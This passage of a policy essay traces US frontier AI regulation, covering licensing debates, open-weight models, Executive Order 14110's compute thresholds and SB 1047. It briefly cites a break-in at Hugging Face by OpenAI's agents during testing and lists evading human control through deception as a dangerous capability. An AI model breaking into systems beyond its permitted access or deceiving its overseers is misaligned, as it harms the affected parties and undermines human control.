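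Licensing had other critics. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, compared it with the approval of new drugs and found that the drug-approval process fits AI badly in several ways. The product that the agency would approve is hard to define, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms. Unlike a pill, an AI model keeps changing after approval, as developers update it and customers adapt it. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued instead that Altman's plan did too little, because licensing alone was not enough, especially if it covered only efforts above a certain scale of capabilities.

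No federal licensing agency followed, and Altman had moved away from the idea by 2025. This counts against the simplest version of the capture argument, because a company that expected a license to protect it would have had reason to keep asking for one. Strong new competitors also appeared. According to CAISI (2026), the US government center that tests AI models, the Beijing company Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, yet in 2026 it released what was probably the most capable open-weight model of the time. A US license requirement would have had little effect on Z.ai, but it could have slowed an American company of the same size.

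The capture objection is therefore weaker against the rules that the United States has considered most seriously than against the 2023 license. Concentration also has other causes. Jernite attributes the leaders' position largely to their money, their computing power and the data they collect from users, none of which depends on a safety law.

### Open models and the concentration of power

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, had argued in May that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it. In his July reply, Howard applied this idea to safety rules for models themselves. The argument has four steps:

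1. A foundation model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that such a tool will never do harm.
2. A developer that has to guarantee safety must therefore keep the model private and offer only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People with access to the full model can study it, retrain it and use it without restrictions, so they have much more power than the customers.
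4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, this difference is itself a danger. Companies, governments and criminals will steal the weights, bribe someone for them or train their own model, while the public still has only the restricted service.

Howard wrote that the rules would be unnecessary but bearable if AI turned out to be less powerful than people feared, but would give control of it to very few people if it turned out to be the most powerful technology in history. He preferred to let experts everywhere study the best models and use them for defense, as programmers do with the open-source software that runs most websites.

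Howard's argument depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers when both have the same model. In software they sometimes can, because a company can fix a flaw soon after finding it. Defending against biological attacks is harder, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than spreading a disease, and one attacker may be enough to spread it. Anderljung and colleagues advised against publishing potentially dangerous models until developers could show that publishing them was safe.

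Howard's third step matches what OpenAI did in 2026, when it initially limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a few testers. Whether such unequal access is worse than the risk of misuse depends on how much a person trusts the company, the government and the public, and more data on the model's abilities will not settle the question.

#### Whether licensing could work

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that a government could enforce a license. Criminals would ignore it, so officials would have to monitor data centers for large training runs, which becomes harder as the cost of training falls. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $1 million after eight and a half years, though language models may follow a different curve.

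Kapoor and Narayanan's other example was Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time. They estimated that training it on 384 Nvidia chips for 60 days cost under $1 million. At the cloud prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour per chip, the total is $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a price near the bottom of the range. Open models were still weaker than GPT-4, as Howard acknowledged, so Falcon did not show that a frontier model was cheap to build.

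The two parts of this case against licensing are hard to reconcile, because a license that nobody can enforce will not do much to reduce competition. It could still do some damage if honest companies obey it and criminals do not, but a severe loss of competition and a complete failure of enforcement are unlikely to happen together.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that a compute threshold would "at most, buy a few years of time". A few years could be very valuable. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also rejects nonproliferation, but on *The Cognitive Revolution* she described an "adaptation buffer", the period between the first demonstration of an ability and the time when it becomes cheap and widely available. Society can use it to prepare, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. In practice the buffer has been much shorter than a few years. A criminal does not have to wait until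 training is cheap, because a well-funded developer may publish a comparable model first.

#### Marginal risk and the 2024 report on open weights

Much of the argument over open models is about marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. A model that only repeats a library book on poisons adds little risk, but one that also corrects a beginner's mistakes in the laboratory may add a lot.

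How dangerous an open model looks depends on what it is compared with. It may look dangerous compared with a search engine but harmless compared with a closed model that anyone can jailbreak. Comparing each new open model only with the previous one also has a drawback, because small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

The executive order of October 2023 required a study of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* on July 30, 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA looked at the risks specific to open weights, not those of AI in general. According to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, NTIA found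 too little evidence to justify restrictions. NTIA recommended that the government leave the weights freely available. In its fact sheet, it said that open models make AI available to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals.

According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA also recommended that the government track how long open models take to match the abilities of the leading closed ones, and develop benchmarks for deciding when to act. The possible actions included restricting access. This was the Biden administration's position in mid-2024, when the leading models were much less capable than those of 2026.

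#### How far open models are behind

Several organizations now measure the delay. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, when it was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the UK's AISI both give estimates for cyber abilities, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports AISI's result.

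| Who measured | What they compared | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, general ability | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI, reported by Semafor | Best open and closed models, cyber ability | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
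| Epoch AI | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The figures differ partly because they come from different tests, and CAISI's covers only one model. The sources also disagree about the trend. Semafor reported that open models were catching up in cyber abilities, while Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability had widened slightly. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the new Chinese model performed significantly below the latest closed models. Still, every estimate in the table is under a year.

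Some of the circumstances behind Howard's argument have changed since July 2023. The best open models were then comparable to the cheaper, second-tier commercial ones, and he feared that safety rules would deny the public access to frontier models. Anyone with the right hardware can now download a model that is months behind the best. He also wrote "We have time" and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 at under 1%. That forecast is hard to defend now that models have gone, in three years, from failing most apprentice-level cyber tasks to finding previously unknown flaws in well-protected software.

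The shorter delay also makes the question of dangerous open models more urgent than it was for NTIA. If open models stay six or seven months behind, one with cyber abilities like GPT-6 Astra's will appear in March or April 2027, unless its developer withholds it. A US restriction would not bind Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3. Once a Chinese company has published a model, the marginal risk of an equally capable American one is small.

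### Regulating uses instead of models

IBM's Christina Montgomery asked the Senate in May 2023 to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Howard agreed, and argued that most law already works this way. If somebody uses a computer to send a blackmail threat, the police arrest the blackmailer, not the computer's manufacturer. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) similarly argued for fitting rules to particular systems and harms, because a chatbot that talks to children and an algorithm that sets prices have little in common.

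Rules about how AI is used have advantages. A legislator can name the harm, an agency that already knows the industry can enforce the rule, and nobody has to decide where the frontier is. They also cover weak models used for dangerous tasks, which a rule for frontier models would miss.

The standard reply is that a general-purpose model has too many users to police one by one, while only a few companies train the most capable models. Punishment after the fact works reasonably well on a bank that discriminates, because the authorities can find it and make it pay. An anonymous person who releases a pathogen is harder to punish, and no fine could make up for the deaths.

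In response, Howard proposed guarding the places where the harm would happen, such as chemical laboratories and machines that print DNA. He also proposed requiring people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, with safety checks in advance for some connections. He admitted that securing every DNA printer would be a big job, but argued that it would be smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers. His argument is strong for biological attacks, which require materials and equipment, but less convincing for cyberattacks, since almost any computer connected to the internet can be a target.

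Howard also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a counterexample, unless testing a model counts as using it. A use-based law could also cover internal tests, but it would then regulate developers, which Howard wanted to avoid.

A government can manage risks in both the development and the use of AI models. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, recommends doing so for frontier and other models. People will still disagree about how much responsibility the maker of a general tool should bear for what its customers do, which is a question of values.

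The spread of open-weight models has strengthened the case for rules on how AI is used. Anderljung and colleagues expected such rules to matter more if millions of people could build frontier models. That is still not possible, but many people can now run models less than a year behind the frontier.

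## October 2023: an executive order sets a computing threshold

In the summer of 2023, two Washington research groups, CNAS and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held workshops on how a law could define frontier AI and what it could require of developers. Participants came from universities, nonprofits and industry, and some were skeptical of frontier regulation. Microsoft and OpenAI lent staff as technical contributors. Helen Toner of CSET, then also on OpenAI's board, and Tim Fist of CNAS published their own conclusions from the discussions.

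On October 30, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Toner and Fist also thought the government should begin by collecting information, but the order used a kind of definition they considered less workable.

### Relative and risk-based definitions

Toner and Fist found two meanings of the word "frontier". A relative definition covers models at or beyond the current cutting edge, so the models it covers change as the field advances. A risk-based definition covers every model above a certain level of danger, however old it is. Shevlane and colleagues had written a relative definition in May, and Anderljung and colleagues had written a risk-based one in July.

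A relative frontier can be thin, containing only models with unprecedented abilities or scale, or thick, also including models that are a little behind. The one-year limit that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2026 gives a thick frontier. GPT-4 belonged to the frontier on any relative definition in March 2023, but by December 2026 it belonged to neither a thin nor a thick one. A risk-based definition would classify it the same way in both years unless the danger it posed had changed.

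The British government used a definition based on danger in September 2023, but for its November summit it defined frontier AI relative to existing models. Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the government also published, adds some narrow AI that could cause harm.

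Toner and Fist acknowledged that a risk-based definition was appealing, because the danger of severe harm was the reason for regulating frontier AI at all. But over time it would include models far behind the state of the art, which people don't normally consider part of the frontier. They thought a relative definition was the most feasible basis for regulation because it would focus the government's attention on new models, which everyone knew least about. Neither definition deals easily with a narrow system such as an advanced version of AlphaFold. They expected that governments would have to manage all of these risks, though perhaps not under one law.

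A relative definition makes sense for a rule meant to inform the government, because officials already have the developer's reports on an older model when it drops out of the definition. But dropping older models is a serious flaw in a rule meant to keep dangerous models away from criminals.

#### Information before licenses

Toner and Fist thought the government could start collecting information soon but was not ready to license models. Developers had no mature methods for managing the risks, and agencies had few people who understood the technology. Heavy requirements might also lead companies to design systems that fell just outside the rules.

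They described a registry, an idea from a Carnegie Endowment commentary. Developers would have to register a large model before anyone could legally use, buy or sell it. A developer would tell the regulator how much compute and what data it had used, how the model was designed, how the model had performed on tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities, and how the developer managed risk and security. The regulator would decide how much of this to publish. The office running the registry could gradually build the expertise needed for stricter rules.

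Toner and Fist proposed a similar sequence for safety tests. There was no agreed set of tests in 2023, so they suggested first requiring developers to report the tests they already ran, and later making some of those tests mandatory. Security against theft was closer to ready for regulation, because standards from other kinds of software already applied.

The disadvantage of this approach is that an agency may learn of a serious danger from a report but have no power to act on it.

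### The order's definition

The legal term in the order was "dual-use foundation model". Neither the definitions nor the reporting requirements use the word "frontier". According to the text, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a dual-use foundation model has all of these features:

- It is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, the method in which the data itself supplies the right answers.
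- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. These closely resemble three of the four dangerous abilities that Anderljung and colleagues had listed in July. The order left out the fourth, mass-producing persuasive disinformation.

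The order's definition is based on risk. It disregards safeguards meant to keep users from reaching an unsafe ability, such as refusals of harmful requests. This makes sense because people already knew that jailbreaks could get around such safeguards. The minimum size is harder to justify, because parameter count was already a poor guide to ability in 2023. A dangerous model with five billion parameters would not have qualified.

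A company could not have been sure whether its next model would meet the last condition, for the same reason that Anderljung and colleagues' definition was hard to apply before training. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until it did, companies had to report under these interim thresholds:

| What had to be reported | Threshold | Roughly equal to |
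|---|---|---|
| Any AI model | More than 10^26 operations in training | 5 times GPT-4's training compute |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training | A third of GPT-3's training compute |
| A cluster of machines in one data center, linked at over 100 gigabits a second | Able to perform 10^20 operations a second in theory | 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips |

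In practice, these numbers replaced the definition. A company only had to compare its planned training compute with 10^26, not decide whether the model would be dangerous. The thresholds also did not match the definition very well. A model that only predicts protein shapes is not useful in a wide range of contexts, but it could exceed the biological threshold. CNAS (2023) gave GPT-4 as an example of what the order called a dual-use model, yet GPT-4 was well below the general threshold.

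### The duty to report

A company that was developing a dual-use foundation model, or intended to, had to tell the government about three things:

- its training activities and plans, and how it protected the training process from attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were guarded
- the results of its red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what it had done about them

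NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had done of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The interim threshold for such models was again 10^26 operations.

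Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, pointed out that the order required a company to report what it had done to test its model and guard the weights, but did not require it to do either. They expected the reporting requirements to push companies strongly toward both, since an empty report would look irresponsible. The requirements gave Commerce no power to forbid a training run or a release, so they were much weaker than the license Altman had proposed in May.

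#### The Defense Production Act

Congress had not passed a law on frontier models, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make sure American industry can meet national defense needs. One section allows the government to demand information from companies, including for studies of what an industry can do.

In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department explained how this applied to AI. Makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were already using AI models, so the government needed to know how many American companies were developing powerful ones. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for military use and safe from hackers. The department's last reason, the closest to Anderljung and colleagues' concerns, was that the government had to prepare for foreign adversaries or terrorists who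 might use such models to develop weapons.

The section that Commerce relied on is about gathering information, so treating a chatbot as a defense supply is reasonable for a reporting duty, even if it may seem odd. The same section would have been a poor basis for a licensing system.

### How high the thresholds were

Anderljung and colleagues had suggested 10^26 FLOP as one possible threshold in July. The order adopted that number without giving a reason. GPT-4 was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer would reach the threshold a little over a year after GPT-4.

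As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above it. That month Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model so far, with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and the usual formula gives:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 38% of the threshold. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. One of the most powerful open-weight models was therefore exempt from reporting under the general threshold, although it was large and useful for many purposes. It would have exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25.

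The threshold for clusters is easier to understand as a length of time. A cluster exactly at the limit could reach the model threshold in:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

No cluster runs at its full theoretical speed, and at 40% of that speed the same training run would take 29 days. A cluster a quarter of that size would be exempt, but at 40% of its speed it could still train a model past 10^26 operations in about four months, and the company would then have to report the model. The government could therefore learn from cluster reports who was able to train a very large model quickly, and from model reports who was training one.

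The order set the threshold for biological models at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold of 10^26. Heim and Koessler estimated, using an optimistic rental price for chips, that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. At the same price, 10^23 would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. They were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for biological models. Specialized biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, the quality of their data matters more, and researchers had not established good scaling laws for them. By July 2024, outside estimates put one biological model above the threshold.

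### The argument for measuring compute

Belfield favors a compute threshold mainly because a company can calculate compute before training a model. People may learn what the model can do only after someone has stolen it.

Heim and Koessler add several other advantages of using compute. A cloud provider can check how much compute a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or model design. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold automatically exempts small companies. A developer also cannot easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because with the same algorithms a smaller training run produces a weaker model, whereas a company could lower its model's score on a test without making the model less dangerous.

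They readily admit that compute is a crude measure of risk. It correlates with a model's loss, loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk, but each link is imperfect. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each of the three correlations is 0.8. If the links are linear and nothing else connects compute with risk, the correlations multiply:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Even if all three links between compute and risk were fairly strong, the overall relationship would be only moderate. The last link may well be the weakest, because the harm a model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

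Heim and Koessler therefore argue that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter. Models above it would have to undergo tests, and the results would determine which safeguards they need. The Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks a pollutant's concentration before it begins a full ecological assessment. Heim and Koessler also argue that most AI rules, including those on biased hiring software and privacy, should not depend on compute at all. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI (2024)* likewise treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as tools with different uses that cannot replace one another.

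In 2024, the AI researcher Sara Hooker called compute thresholds written into law "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes fast (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism overlooked the thresholds' purpose and misdescribed the rules that used them.

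Hooker's criticism is strongest against a law that requires expensive safeguards for every model above a fixed number. The executive order required only reports, so the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would just have had some paperwork to do. The bigger problem was that the government would not be told about a dangerous model below the threshold. How well the threshold worked depends mostly on how capable such a model can be.

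#### Gaming the threshold

Toner and Fist expected companies to look for loopholes if strict rules depended on compute. American banks must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large payments into smaller ones. A developer might similarly divide a large training run into parts, or find a creative way to count its compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not always disclose or even track exactly how much compute they use.

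The workshop participants discussed adding other criteria, such as test results, the money or energy used in development, and the number of users. Toner and Fist described two ways to combine them. A law could set a very high compute threshold and use the other criteria to bring in more models, or it could cover many models and let companies show that theirs should be exempt. The EU chose something like the second method. Its threshold is lower than the American one, and a provider above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The American order set a high threshold but had no other criteria to bring in a dangerous model below it.

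### Capable models below the threshold

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, as Altman had told the Senate, and better chips make each operation cheaper. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) generally favors rules based on compute but warns that both trends will weaken many of them over time.

The trends affect a fixed threshold differently. Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a developer could match a 10^26 model with:

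10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP

That model would be far below the threshold. Cheaper chips do not change the number of operations in a training run, but they let more companies exceed the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million training run would cost about $26 million after three years. With both trends, a company could train an equally capable model for a little over $3 million.

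These trends also make it unclear whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so that it keeps covering equally capable models. But the regulator has a reason to raise it if tests show that models just above it are harmless, or if it starts to cover many small companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects, as a median estimate, that 165 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will have exceeded the order's threshold of 10^26, which covered no known model in mid-2024. In Toner and Fist's terms, the threshold began by covering a very thin frontier and would come to cover a broad fixed category unless somebody raised it.

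#### DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek provided the best-known example of a strong model trained with relatively little compute. It released DeepSeek-V3 with open weights in December 2024 and reported performance comparable to that of leading closed models. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives:

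6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 3% of the order's threshold, less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and below the EU's threshold. The figure leaves out DeepSeek's experiments and failed attempts, so it does not include all the compute needed to develop the model from scratch, but the order's threshold also left those out.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with further training in reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as an open model trained with rewards for correct final answers. Such a model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it much better at mathematics and programming problems.

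DeepSeek is strong evidence that a threshold of 10^26 operations misses some highly capable models. It is weaker evidence that compute no longer matters, because a richer company could use the same methods with more compute. A different threshold would not have required DeepSeek to report, because the duty applied to American companies and DeepSeek is a Chinese company that trained its models in China.

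#### Distillation and further training

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. The smaller model gains some of the stronger model's ability, but its training compute does not include the compute used to train the stronger model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* names distillation as one way to achieve comparable capabilities while staying below a threshold. It also notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

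*Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared models distilled from a reasoning model's worked solutions with models trained on ordinary answers, accounting for the compute each used. Training on worked solutions was worth the compute for models with about 7 billion parameters or more. Smaller models used a lot of compute and performed poorly, and they reasoned at greater length when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. Distillation therefore needs a reasonably capable model to start from, as Heim and Koessler had suggested about such improvements in general. But training a model with 7 billion parameters on as much text as Llama 3.1 405B takes about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the order's threshold.

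Heim and Koessler recommended leaving fine-tuning and other later improvements out of the count because these used little compute, many companies carried them out, and the scaling laws described only the original training. Yet they cited estimates that such improvements could raise a model's performance as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At the low end, an improved Llama 3.1 405B would perform like a model trained with 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, while its official count stayed at 3.8 × 10^25. They suggested that regulators could allow for this by setting the threshold about ten times lower.

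### Compute spent in use

A training threshold does not count the compute used to run a model. This mattered little in 2023, because chatbots mostly answered immediately. Reasoning models can do better when they use more compute to work through a problem for longer, try it many times or check their answers.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a simple model of this trade, in which half the training compute and twice the compute in use give the same performance. If T is training compute and I is the compute spent on each answer, performance depends only on their product:

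T × I

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then match one trained with 10^26 by using a hundred times as much computation on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the same two numbers as an example of what might be possible.

The cost of that trade depends on how many answers somebody needs. A company with millions of customers would pay a hundred times as much for every question. A criminal planning one attack might need only a few good answers. As a rough guide, a model uses two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. If DeepSeek-V3 wrote a million tokens of reasoning, it would use:

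2 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^6 = 7.4 × 10^16 FLOP

An A100 chip would take about four minutes to perform that many operations at its full theoretical speed, and much longer in practice. Training V3 took more than 40 million times as many operations.

This exchange has limits, because more compute in use brings diminishing returns, as more training does. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a GPT-4-level model might not make good use of 100,000 times as much compute, because methods for using it plateau and researchers need time to improve them. It also shows a case where performance kept rising as compute increased 10,000-fold. The paper concludes that this trend threatens the whole approach of regulating by training compute.

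Heim and Koessler predicted in 2024 that improvements made after a model's original training would not let it skip several generations. Part of their argument still holds, because the developers of larger models can use the same improvements and stay ahead. This is a good defense of a threshold meant to find the leading models, but it is less helpful for one meant to find dangerous models, because a model below the threshold that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous even if a better model exists above it.

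A regulator cannot simply add the compute used to run a model to the total used to train it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that the rule would then depend on how each customer uses the model as well as on the model, so the same weights could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. It suggests that a second, lower threshold might keep the approach workable. The government would have learned from the executive order's reports on clusters where large amounts of computing power were, but not what anyone used them for.

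*Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the existing laws with a training threshold placed any duty on compute used to run models. It still recommends such thresholds as a first screening, with other rules for what happens after training. This is close to Heim and Koessler's original view, but by 2026 the screening would miss more. One alternative is to test capabilities directly. A 2026 executive order does this for cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

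### What companies reported, and the end of the order

On January 26, 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the survey at Stanford that day, saying that companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model", according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. Her description was broader than the order, which set a threshold far above the computing used to train most language models.

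Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the government had compelled developers of the most powerful systems to report their safety test results and their large computing clusters. Commerce had also proposed the rule for cloud companies with foreign customers.

The public learned little about the answers because the Defense Production Act generally keeps such information confidential. In September 2024, Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, all of them large technology companies. It also said that all or virtually all models in use were below the 10^26 threshold, so the order's main reporting rule applied mostly to companies' plans during its first year.

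The September proposal would have replaced the single survey with regular reports. Every quarter, a company would tell Commerce about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it had or planned within six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer detailed questions from Commerce. A separate survey would cover biological models.

The proposal also specified that one multiplication followed by one addition would count as two operations, which matches the usual formula for training compute. A cluster would no longer have to be in a single data center, but its machines would need faster connections, at over 300 gigabits a second. The proposal was less clear about whether two successive runs on the same model would count together, and this ambiguity might have allowed the kind of splitting Toner and Fist had warned about.

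Commerce estimated the total work for all companies at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or a little over eight weeks of work for one person. This is a very small burden compared with a training run that costs $70 million.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The order had been in force for less than 15 months. A new order that month (Federal Register, 2025) directed White House advisers to immediately review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under the old one. The revocation ended the president's instruction to collect reports on large models. It did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could use the same law to demand those reports again.

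## 2024 and 2025: state laws define the frontier developer

The executive order ended with the Biden presidency. By then, California's legislature had passed a bill that used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and the governor had vetoed it. A second California bill became law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with very similar definitions. The new laws also sort frontier developers by revenue, which neither the order nor the 2023 pledges did.

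### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill also covered versions that someone else had spent $10 million or more developing or modifying, and it applied to any company doing business in California.

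The cost test was a late addition. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that critics expected a compute threshold alone to cover far more than frontier models as computing got cheaper. At the price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a training run would reach $100 million at:

(100 ÷ 70) × 10^26 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

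If the price halved, the same money would buy 2.9 × 10^26 operations. A cost test protects small companies, but as prices fall it also exempts larger and larger models. One company's model could be covered because it cost $110 million to train, while an identical model that another company built a year later for $80 million could be exempt.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" and have a written safety and security protocol, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes AI safety bill*. The shutdown duty applied to models that the company directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), so a developer would not have had to shut down copies that other people had downloaded.

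Developers also had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain kinds of events causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If a company failed to do so and such a harm followed, the attorney general could sue for damages. These rules required much more than the executive order had, but unlike the license Altman had proposed, they did not require a company to get permission to train or release a model.

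### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be "equally or even more dangerous". He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

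Governor Newsom had a point when he objected that SB 1047 overlooked small models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller version of its first reasoning model, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill almost certainly would not have covered it. SB 1047 also had no separate threshold for specialized models, whereas the executive order had set a much lower threshold for biological models.

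Among general-purpose models, however, the most dangerous abilities found so far have appeared first in the leading companies' strongest models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was months ahead of the best open-weight models in cyber ability. A law aimed at the largest models would have covered many new dangers when they first appeared but missed the cheaper models that later reached the same level.

Newsom's argument is also a weak reason for a veto, because exempting large models does nothing about small ones. He could have asked for a wider bill, but a year later he signed one with the same compute threshold and no provision for small specialized models, so his objection applies equally to that law. The two bills differ mainly in the duties they impose. A law that mostly requires disclosure, like the one he signed, does less damage if it covers the wrong models than one that creates liability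 for harm, like the one he vetoed.

Wiener responded that the veto left companies building a very powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. Supporters had mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, not as a measurement of danger. On Newsom's other complaint, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that developers must make powerful systems safe while building them, because nobody can enforce rules of use on every user, let alone on the systems themselves.

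Critics of the bill had worried that the threshold would become obsolete without a way to add other measures later (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Several legislators in California, New York and Michigan then turned from liability toward transparency.

### The California Report

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a study of how the state should govern generative AI. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published on June 17, 2025. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others can check those disclosures. It does not support or oppose any bill.

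One chapter is about thresholds, which the report defines as simple rules that compare a quantity with a fixed value. It describes four kinds and compares each with a rule from another field:

| What is measured | Example for AI | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Businesses with at most 10 employees are exempt from some records of workplace injuries |
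| The cost of development | Spending on compute | Plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant, need a permit |
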